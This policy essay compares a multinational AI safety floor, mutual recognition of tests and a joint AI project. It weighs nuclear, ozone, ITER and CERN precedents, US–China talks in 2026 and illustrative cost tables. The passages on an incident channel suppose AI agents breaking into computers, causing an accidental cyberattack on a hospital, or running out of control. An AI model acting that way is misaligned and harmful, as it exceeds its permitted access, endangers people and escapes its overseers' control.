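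Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Inspections are only part of the reason, since bombs are hard to make and many countries rely on American protection. Supporters of a safety floor can still argue that inspection of national programmes was tried and did some good despite its flaws, while international ownership never began. Supporters of a joint project can reply that inspectors missed a determined cheat, as the advisers had predicted.

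The treaty is a weaker precedent for a race between great powers because it let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons, and they went on to build tens of thousands more. They limited some of these through separate agreements. Harack and colleagues write that new methods of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Under that treaty, each side sent inspectors to the other's sites, which suggests that hostile governments can accept intrusive checks when the subject is narrow and the objects are easy to count.

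### How AI differs from fissile material

AI chips are easier to control at their source than uranium, which many countries can mine. If the few makers of advanced chips recorded every sale, a government would struggle to build a large new supply in secret. It would still have any chips it had hidden before the records began, but these would fall behind newer ones.

Hidden AI projects, however, should become harder to find. The computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has changed little. If the computing requirement halved each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need 1,250 in three years, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as computing requirements fall, the search for hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail.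 Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites should remain more reliable.

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice if some is missing. But a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing wrong. The copy could then run in a country that had never carried out a large training run and so had not broken a ban on them.

The 1946 plan also relied on a simple sign of cheating, the existence of a national plant. A large data centre is not such a sign, because companies need many of them to run AI for their customers. For the same test to work for AI, the equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority would have to own the large data centres, not only the programme that trains new models. Most designs for a joint project do not include this, so their inspectors would have to determine what a legal data centre is really doing, a problem the advisers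 wanted to avoid.

If the coded records proposed by Harack and colleagues prove reliable, a data centre might be able to keep a complete and private record of its own use, which nobody in 1946 could make a reactor do. That would weaken the old objection to inspecting national programmes.

Detecting cheating would not help against a host that seizes a joint project. If a government seized a data centre holding a finished model and could decrypt it, it might start using the model the same day. A government that took over an atomic plant in 1946 would have needed time to turn its material into bombs, and the other states could have used that time to respond.

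## Whether the countries that matter would join

Inspectors can visit only the countries that let them in, and penalties for cheating apply only to countries that have agreed to the rules. Even an agreement with good rules would leave the race much as it was if the countries that matter did not join.

### Which countries have to take part

An agreement removes the pressure to race only if it covers the rival its members fear. The United States and China each see the other as that rival, and together they have most of the world's AI computing power.

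A multinational minimum safety standard therefore needs both countries to join. Its penalties also depend on other countries. Withholding chips works only if Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperate, because TSMC and ASML are based there, and an import ban has little effect unless a large market such as the EU takes part.

Any two countries can agree to recognize each other's safety tests, which saves their developers money whether or not others join. But such an agreement between Britain and Japan would not reduce the United States' reasons to fear China. A joint project needs either both the United States and China as members or a ban on outside development that the excluded power obeys. Any country can act on its own, but that does not restrain its rival.

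A country that stays out could build frontier AI itself, though few countries have the chips. It could more easily host developers who want to escape the rules, or buy from careless developers, which would keep them in business.

### How leakage works

Economists measure pollution leakage as a rate. If a treaty cuts its members' emissions by 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 30 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and total emissions still fall by 70 tonnes.

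AI development could shift to countries that haven't joined in several ways. A developer could move abroad, or customers could switch to a foreign developer with lower costs, which would then grow. Members could also buy fewer chips, making chips cheaper for everyone else. Staff and model weights can move within days, but a large data centre takes much longer to build, so a company could change its legal home long before it moved its training. Minimum safety rules that cover data centres as well as companies would be harder to escape.

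In a race, the danger depends mostly on how close the best careless developer is to the front, so the rate at which careless projects move abroad is a poor guide to it. Pollution is different because it adds up, so 30 tonnes abroad does the same damage as 30 tonnes at home. Suppose common safety rules end ten careless projects and three start up elsewhere. If all three are two years behind the leaders, they put little pressure on the member countries to race, although criminals could still misuse their models. If one of them is level with the leaders, almost all of the pressure returns.

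### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to make a country join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asked in the 1990s which treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. His book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) sets out the theory and tests it on real agreements.

Suppose there are ten similar countries. A country that takes precautions gives up 5 units of benefit and spares every country, including itself, 2 units of harm. A country acting alone would give up 5 to avoid 2, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each avoids 20 units of harm and gains 15 overall.

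Yet a treaty among all ten would not last. A country that left would save 5 and lose only 2 in protection, as long as the others stayed. Countries would keep leaving until three remained. Each of the three gains 1, because it avoids 6 in harm and spends 5. The treaty is stable at this size because if one more country left, the other two would lose 1 each by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would get nothing. The seven outsiders gain 6 each without spending anything.

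A minimum participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it, may not solve the problem. If all ten had to ratify, a country that refused would give up 15 if the treaty then failed. But the other nine would still gain 13 each by going ahead without it, and a country that expected them to do so would refuse and collect 18.

Rewards can make joining worthwhile if the members can afford them, but trade measures can do the same at lower cost. Suppose there are ten countries, members stop trading with outsiders, and each country loses 1 for every trading partner it gives up. With five members, an outsider loses 5 in trade by staying out. It would lose 7 by joining, a net 3 from taking precautions and 4 in trade with the remaining outsiders, so it stays out. With seven members, an outsider would lose 7 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it joins.

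The trade ban therefore has a tipping point. If too few countries have joined, the ban gives members a reason to leave. The minimum participation rule can prevent this by delaying the treaty until enough countries have ratified it. If the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified, none of the eight does better by leaving, and the other two do better by joining.

### Why two rivals are easier than ten

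A treaty between two countries avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose that in the payoff example a treaty takes effect only if both countries join. Neither country can then stay out and benefit from the other's restraint, so refusing yields 5 and joining yields 8. Cheating after joining is still a danger.

That calculation assumes that the countries are evenly matched. If the leader expects to win and values the resulting security at 4, racing is worth 9 to it, so it will reject a treaty worth 8. The laggard would lose the same 4, so racing is worth only 1 to it and the treaty would leave it 7 better off. It could give the leader 2 of that gain, leaving the leader with 10 and itself with 6. In practice, it might do this by accepting that the leader stays ahead.

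For both countries to join, their estimates of who would win the race also have to agree. An American government that expects to win and a Chinese government that expects to catch up may both prefer to race, although at least one of them is wrong. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, made a similar point at a discussion reported by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

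### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful test of Barrett's theory concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a general convention that set no limits. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this reduction into a ban.

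The protocol had a minimum participation rule. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, which together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A government that ratified early therefore knew that it would not bear the cost with only a handful of others.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, and later to stop selling CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, but decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. This precedent favours the narrower version of the AI import rule, which covers only models and access to them.

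Poorer countries objected that they would be paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to pay their costs of switching from CFCs. The fund's budget for its first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both countries had large populations and few refrigerators, so their future use of CFCs could have cancelled out much of other countries' cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

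About 30 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol when it took effect in January 1989, and every member of the United Nations had by September 2009. Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade measures, which members rarely had to use because so few countries stayed out. But the fund and the trade measures arrived within a few years of each other, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

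Substitutes made limits on CFCs much easier to accept. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. Consumers gave up very little, because a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. Changing refrigerants also did not make any country militarily weaker.

The United States would have gained from acting alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the Montreal Protocol to the country at about $21 billion and the benefit, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at more than $3.5 trillion. American cuts would have brought an estimated benefit of well over $1 trillion even if no other country had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. In the payoff example, the harm was far above 6, the level at which a country should be careful whatever its rival does. The protocol was needed mainly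 to bring in countries with less to gain.

A government that gives up a dangerous frontier AI model has no substitute for it, as there was for the coolants that damaged the ozone layer. The nearest equivalent would be safety methods that take little time or money and leave a model as capable as before. Most developers would presumably adopt those without a treaty, just as DuPont had a commercial reason to sell new coolants. As long as safety takes extra time, trade measures and rewards would have to do more to persuade countries to join an AI treaty than they did for the ozone treaty.

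### Technology in return for restraint

The ozone fund paid countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. A leading AI power could instead offer technology to a rival, a bargain that Stafford and Trager analyse in a preliminary paper. In their model, two states add to their stocks of AI knowledge by doing research. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and any discovery by the leader might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, while the loser is harmed. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

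Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap between them never changes. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and the race begins again. The leader is sure of finishing first, and the laggard keeps receiving tested technology without doing the research itself. If both states were equally accident-prone, the expected number of accidents in each period would fall by half, because only one of them would be doing research.

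Whether both states would accept the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. Stafford and Trager work through a case in which the harm of coming second is four times the benefit of coming first. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both states accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader feels safe enough to refuse. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

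Higher stakes can make a bargain easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the cost of losing in their model to a quarter of its earlier value, so that it equalled the value of winning, the leader had less to fear from a race and refused a deal however large or small its lead. A very large lead can prevent a race. If ordinary AI discoveries are worth little, a laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, with or without a deal.

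Paying the laggard to stop racing does not always work as well as sharing technology with it. If the leader only pays, the gap grows with each discovery until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its side of the deal.

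The bargain can also survive poor inspection, even though the laggard might do research in secret while still collecting the leader's discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that such cheating sometimes destroys the bargain, but not when transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents would do great harm. In those cases the small chance of winning doesn't justify the secret research. The first condition is worrying for governments that think transformative AI is close.

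Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft that only barred the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between those allowed to have it and those not. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of them could build one within a decade. The two powers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the revised text in June 1968.

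It is harder to establish whether the bargain worked. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge a historian's argument that the United States, when it ratified the treaty, did not see civilian help as something given in exchange for restraint.

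Separating civilian from dangerous technology would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A power station looks different from a bomb, but the same general-purpose AI model can write software, plan an attack and help build its successor. The United States might share its older models, but those could help China build newer ones. It could more safely share methods of testing and operating AI, which Stafford and Trager also count as technology, but China would be unlikely to give up frontier AI for those methods alone.

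Trump does not want to share the American technological lead with China, according to VOA, and the chip rule of November 2026 is meant to widen that lead. In the model, a leader that gets further ahead may lose its reason to offer a deal. China would also have to accept that the United States would reach transformative AI first, and the deal would not restrain what the United States did afterwards.

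### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round. But that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

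Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials met in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Roytburg (2026) observed in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting safety rules at the time.

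The September summit produced two arrangements. A regular dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a direct channel would let the governments contact each other about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on communication in military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not make clear what kind of incident would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

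The channel's usefulness depends on those details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the system and a common threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

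A channel between the two countries would work only if both had a duty to report, and that duty would be a small part of a set of common minimum safety rules. The channel would not slow either country down, but it could prevent a disaster in which a government mistakes a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack and retaliates.

Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping people in command of them. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Exchanging methods is a smaller step than exchanging results, and a much smaller step than accepting the other side's results in place of one's own.

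### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Before the meeting, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah. A day earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that the lack of global governance posed an enormous risk.

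Accounts of what the two men then agreed differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. If this is accurate, it would be a start on common safety rules between the two countries that matter most. But the article also says they agreed to extend their trade truce, whereas Reuters reported that an extension would probably have to wait for their next meeting, so BigGo's account should be treated with caution.

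The official statements are vaguer. In the Chinese account, as reported by Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for the countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account. Neither report of the Chinese account mentions guardrails.

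The two presidents also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that day and issued a joint declaration. It covers UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Newsbomb's Greek article *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which prints the text, points out that the declaration does not mention AI.

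A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. An armed drone that chose its own target might comply with this narrower version but break the broader one.

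No written statement from the talks included the understanding that humans would control military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding resembles the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons but covers more. It suggests that both governments will discuss military AI, which the certification scheme for a floor leaves out. But it concerns how armies use AI and doesn't limit how fast either country develops it. Bessent said that competition for the lead would continue, and called a US lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

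### China's stated position

China says it wants international rules centred on the United Nations. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He said China was ready to continue the talks on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity. Earlier in the year, Xi had called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah.

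This sounds closer to a multinational floor than anything Trump has said. But Xi and Guo did not offer to slow Chinese development or to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. A central role for the UN would also suit China's diplomacy, because China would have more support among the UN's members than in a small group of American allies. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

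China rejects American chip controls. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times argue that more controls will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. Bessent saw some evidence of this in China's few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. However, he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

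The United States cannot press China to accept a safety floor by threatening to cut off chips it already withholds. It could offer to relax its export controls for countries that meet the floor, but American politics makes that unlikely soon. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling that they would push for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January.

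Some Democrats also want stricter safety rules. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang urged researchers to change course, which shows some concern at the top of a company that had not signed the Paris Call. General support for restraint does not show which treaty such people would accept.

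### How far each arrangement is from agreement

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies in Florida. The summit is on 14 and 15 December, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes how the American hosts have built the agenda around deregulation, energy and technological innovation. Global minimum safety rules would fit poorly with that agenda. Britain, whose prime minister wants to broker an AI agreement, takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

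The table ranks the arrangements from nearest to furthest, judged by what both the American and Chinese governments had accepted by late November 2026.

| Arrangement | What both governments have accepted | What they would still have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| National action alone | Each sets its own rules | Nothing |
| Recognition of selected test results | A dialogue on AI risks | Sharing results for real models and relying on them |
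| A floor for a few shared dangers | A channel for reporting incidents | Compulsory tests, a common threshold and some inspection |
| A broad floor with trade penalties | Nothing comparable | Limits on their leading developers, and penalties for breaking them |
| A joint project | Nothing comparable | Shared technology and an end to separate frontier development |

Recognition ranks second, slightly ahead of the narrow floor. It requires less new law, but the United States would have to trust a Chinese laboratory, or China an American one. A narrow floor lets each government test its own developers. It would also suit the dialogue's likely subjects, since Bessent has said that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. But Trump opposes international regulation of any form, which counts against the floor,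 and Bessent already expects to exchange testing methods, which favors recognition. If the two governments went beyond test results and accepted each other's approvals, recognition would fall below the narrow floor, because each would need to trust the other's whole regulatory system.

Allies could probably agree on mutual recognition or a fairly demanding minimum standard well before the United States and China agreed on a weak one. Several allies already test models together, and the September and November declarations show that many governments want common standards. An agreement among allies would still do little about the rivalry that drives the race.

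The arrangements closest to agreement also do the least to ease that rivalry. McGuire thought in the autumn that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. His judgement and this ranking both apply to late 2026, and positions on such questions can change quickly. Governments took two and a half years to move from an ozone convention without limits to a treaty with binding limits, and in that time scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

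## What each arrangement would cost

A government willing to join either arrangement still has to pay for it. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill lists cost-sharing first among a joint project's attractions for the United States. Supporters of common minimum safety rules can reply that inspectors cost little compared with data centres. Both claims can be true because they are about different costs that fall on different people.

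### Who pays for what

| Cost | Multinational floor | Mutual recognition | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Developers | Developers | Members |
| Inspection | Governments | Governments, each checking its partners | Members, who must also watch outsiders |
| Repeated tests | Developers, in each market | Developers, where a partner rejects their results | Mostly disappear |
| Building AI | Companies and their investors | Companies and their investors | Members and other shareholders |
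| Security against theft | Developers | Developers | Members |

Under a floor or mutual recognition, private investors risk their money on data centres and new models, and taxpayers pay only for regulators and inspectors. Under a joint project, taxpayers would pay much of the cost of building AI, so governments could spend far more even if the total cost were lower. Customers might also pay more, since the project would have no competitor to keep its prices down.

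Two other costs, negotiating time and the loss of national control, don't appear in any budget.

### An illustrative comparison

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total cost of minimum common safety rules, mutual recognition or a joint project. The numbers here are invented to show how the costs combine.

Suppose two rival blocs follow the same minimum safety rules, and each spends 100 on building AI, 10 on safety work and 2 on inspection. If they also accept each other's test results, each might save 1 on repeated tests. Under a joint project, they would together spend 150 on one larger programme, 15 on safety work and 10 on extra security.

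| | Floor | Floor with recognition | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Safety work | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Inspection | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Extra security | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **224** | **222** | **175** |

The joint project is 49 cheaper than the floor. Building one system instead of two saves 50, and the savings on safety work and inspection roughly cancel out the cost of extra security. So the difference in cost depends almost entirely on how large a programme the members choose to build.

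MacAskill wants a very large joint project, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. If the project spent 300 on building AI instead of 150, its total cost would be 325, or 101 more than the floor. A joint project saves money only if its members are willing to build less than they would separately.

Changing two of the smaller assumptions would move the joint project's saving in opposite directions. The project's members would have to check that nobody was building frontier AI elsewhere, and if that cost 4, the saving would fall to 45. A strict floor might require each bloc to protect its models to the same standard as the joint project. If that cost each bloc 10, the floor's total would rise to 244 and the saving to 69.

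### Hedge programmes

A member of a joint project might worry that the project will fail or that another member will seize it. The member could protect itself by keeping a national AI programme in reserve, known as a hedge programme. In the example, spending 24.5 per bloc on hedge programmes, or 49 in total, would cancel the saving. That is about a quarter of what each bloc spent when it built AI separately.

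A hedge may be too small if each bloc keeps only a quarter of its old programme, because researchers who do no frontier work fall behind or leave, and chips go out of date. If each bloc kept half, the hedges would cost 100 and the total would be 275, well above the cost of the floor.

Hedging would cost some members less than others. A country with large commercial data centres already has chips it could switch from running models to training them. MacAskill's plan would put half of the computing power on American soil, giving the United States much of a hedge at no extra cost. The other founders would have to share the remaining half or pay for more. But a hedge looks much like preparation for cheating, so one member's hedge could frighten the others into enlarging theirs.

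Allies might even have to pay for a rival programme before a joint project exists. MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the United States refused to share control. The name refers to the aircraft maker that European governments backed to compete with American companies. The threat would be more convincing if the allies had already started building it.

Governments pay to avoid depending on others, though so far on a small scale. In October 2026, Britain added £60 million to its Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country could not afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). No one has published an estimate for a reserve able to restart frontier development, but it would surely cost many times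 £60 million.

### What data centres cost

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the total could reach $828 billion with a fifth company included. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (IBTimes Australia).

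Most of this money is for AI, but much of it pays for computers that serve customers, so the total overstates what the companies spend on creating frontier models. If computing power keeps growing as it has, MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, nearly 40 per cent more than the four companies' capital spending for 2026. A run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion, close to a third of annual American output. MacAskill thinks governments might find it politically difficult to spend even $1 trillion.

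In his plan, members invest in proportion to their shares. If investors bought every share except the tenth reserved for countries that keep the rules, a project costing $1 trillion would need about $580 billion from the United States and about $165 billion from the other eight founders together. Later members and companies would have to invest the remaining $255 billion or so.

Governments could make the work cheaper or quicker in ways that companies cannot. MacAskill suggests they could promise to buy large numbers of chips years ahead, which would make it less risky for manufacturers to expand, and could build power stations or relax planning rules. Governments could do most of this for private companies too.

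Private money may also become scarcer. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet lost $500 billion in market value in one day in October after disappointing results. If investors became unwilling to fund the next generation of models, governments would have a stronger reason to share the cost, but the race would also slow down even without an agreement.

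### What testing and inspection cost

Testing is cheap by comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its full cost is higher, because it also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. A hundred institutes with budgets of £66 million a year would cost a little over 1 per cent of what the four American companies plan to spend.

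The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the nearest guide to the cost of an international inspectorate. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. Verification costs an average of less than €1 million for each of the agency's 180 members, but they don't pay equally. According to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), some still pay a reduced share of the inspection bill and 32 others make up the difference. An agreement on common safety rules could use the same method to make joining cheaper for poorer countries.

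AI inspectors might need far more resources than the IAEA has, because AI changes faster than nuclear technology and the most promising inspection methods require new monitoring devices and perhaps a guarded data centre in a neutral country. Nobody appears to have estimated the cost of a full system. Still, an inspectorate with ten times the IAEA's verification budget would cost €1.7 billion a year, far less than 1 per cent of the four companies' capital spending. The 2 that each bloc spends on inspection in the example is probably too high.

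Member states may underfund an inspection agency even if it costs little. The IAEA's members froze its 2026 budget without allowing for inflation, although they were asking it to do more. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it could pay for its operations only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid their share for the year. A country that wanted to weaken AI inspections could do so by paying late. Members could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance or by charging developers a fee.

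### ITER's costs and delays

The example also assumes that a joint project keeps to its budget. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has gone over budget. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it together. They first expected to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020, at a cost of $10 billion after inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). The estimate rose by $5.2 billion in 2016 and by another $5.2 billion in 2024, and full operation is now due in 2039.

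On those figures, the cost has doubled. Scientific American reports a steeper rise, from €5 billion in the original plan to more than €20 billion before the 2024 increase. The total is hard to establish because members supply many of the parts themselves instead of paying cash. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that ITER's director-general declined to give a total in 2024 for this reason. The Congressional Research Service puts American contributions at more than $2.9 billion, or about 9 per cent of the international cost, which would imply a total above $32 billion.

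Outside review did not prevent further delays at ITER. In 2016, independent reviewers confirmed that the first stage needed another €4.6 billion and could not begin before December 2025 (Kramer, 2016, *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*). The project now plans to start in 2034.

In a presentation, Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, blamed the project's problems on late deliveries, poor-quality parts, trouble with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and unrealistic plans. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) reports that France's nuclear regulator halted work partly over concerns about radiation. The European Court of Auditors found that the agency managing Europe's contribution concentrated on technical risks and paid less attention to others, such as having the wrong staff in place and relying too much on outside contractors, according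 to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

Some of these problems could have occurred in a reactor that one country built alone. Changing the material of the reactor's inner wall, for example, added about $1 billion. But shared ownership probably made the problems worse. The members divided the machine's components among themselves, so one member's late part can delay the whole project. American law also required the government to secure a share of the high-technology manufacturing at least equal to the country's financial contribution, which is a poor way to choose suppliers.

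ITER has since reorganised itself and revised its main contracts. Its director-general, Barabaschi (2025), says that it is now progressing strongly and that the 2024 plan is feasible, but he is not a neutral judge.

### CERN and the first Intelsat satellite

CERN has a much better record. Its members pay into a common budget roughly in proportion to their national incomes, and the laboratory designs its own accelerators and buys most of the parts. It had built several before it began the Large Hadron Collider, which its members approved in the 1990s. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million Swiss francs more than the 2.6 billion planned. The collider started in 2008, three years late, and helped physicists discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

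Intelsat was faster still, launching its first satellite in 1965, a year after its founders signed the agreement, though COMSAT had ordered the satellite before they signed. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, members could expect contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies were competitive on price and quality.

In the example, an overrun of 18 per cent, close to the collider's, would raise the joint project's total from 175 to about 207 and cut the saving from 49 to 17. If its cost doubled, as ITER's did, the total would be 350, far more than the floor. Any overrun above 28 per cent would make the joint project more expensive than separate programmes that kept to their budgets. But the separate programmes might also overrun. Alphabet has raised its spending plans repeatedly this year, and Meta blamed higher component prices when it raised its forecast.

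A joint AI project should be easier to build than a fusion reactor, because companies already know how to build data centres and can buy the same chips for each one. Hiring existing developers, as MacAskill proposes, should also help. But spreading the data centres over several countries would give each country a reason to demand its share of the work.

### Time and national control

Delay harms a joint AI project more than it harms ITER. A fusion reactor that is finished late can still be used for its experiments, but an AI project that falls behind an outside developer loses the lead that was meant to give it time to be careful.

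Negotiations also cause delay. The four companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in the past two years, which is about as long as Intelsat's founders took to agree. If governments had begun talks in 2024 on a project to match that spending, and had fixed its budget at the start, the budget would now cover little more than a third of what they needed. A floor of common safety rules needs no such budget, although its thresholds can go out of date while governments negotiate.

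Waiting for an agreement harms everyone exposed to the race, including countries with no part in the talks. If the payoffs in the earlier example of two developers are yearly, each year without an agreement leaves each country 3 worse off, because both get 5 instead of 8. No source has estimated the real loss, which would require knowing how much danger an extra year of racing adds. Delay in agreeing on mutual recognition does less harm. Developers keep repeating tests, but the race would have continued even with an agreement.

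The loss of national control is also hard to express in money. States would give up much more control in a joint project than under a common safety floor or mutual recognition, and some would give up more than others. The United States has several frontier developers and would have to share control of technology in which it now leads, whereas New Zealand has none. Smaller members would gain a say in that technology but would depend on a project that might become more powerful than they are.
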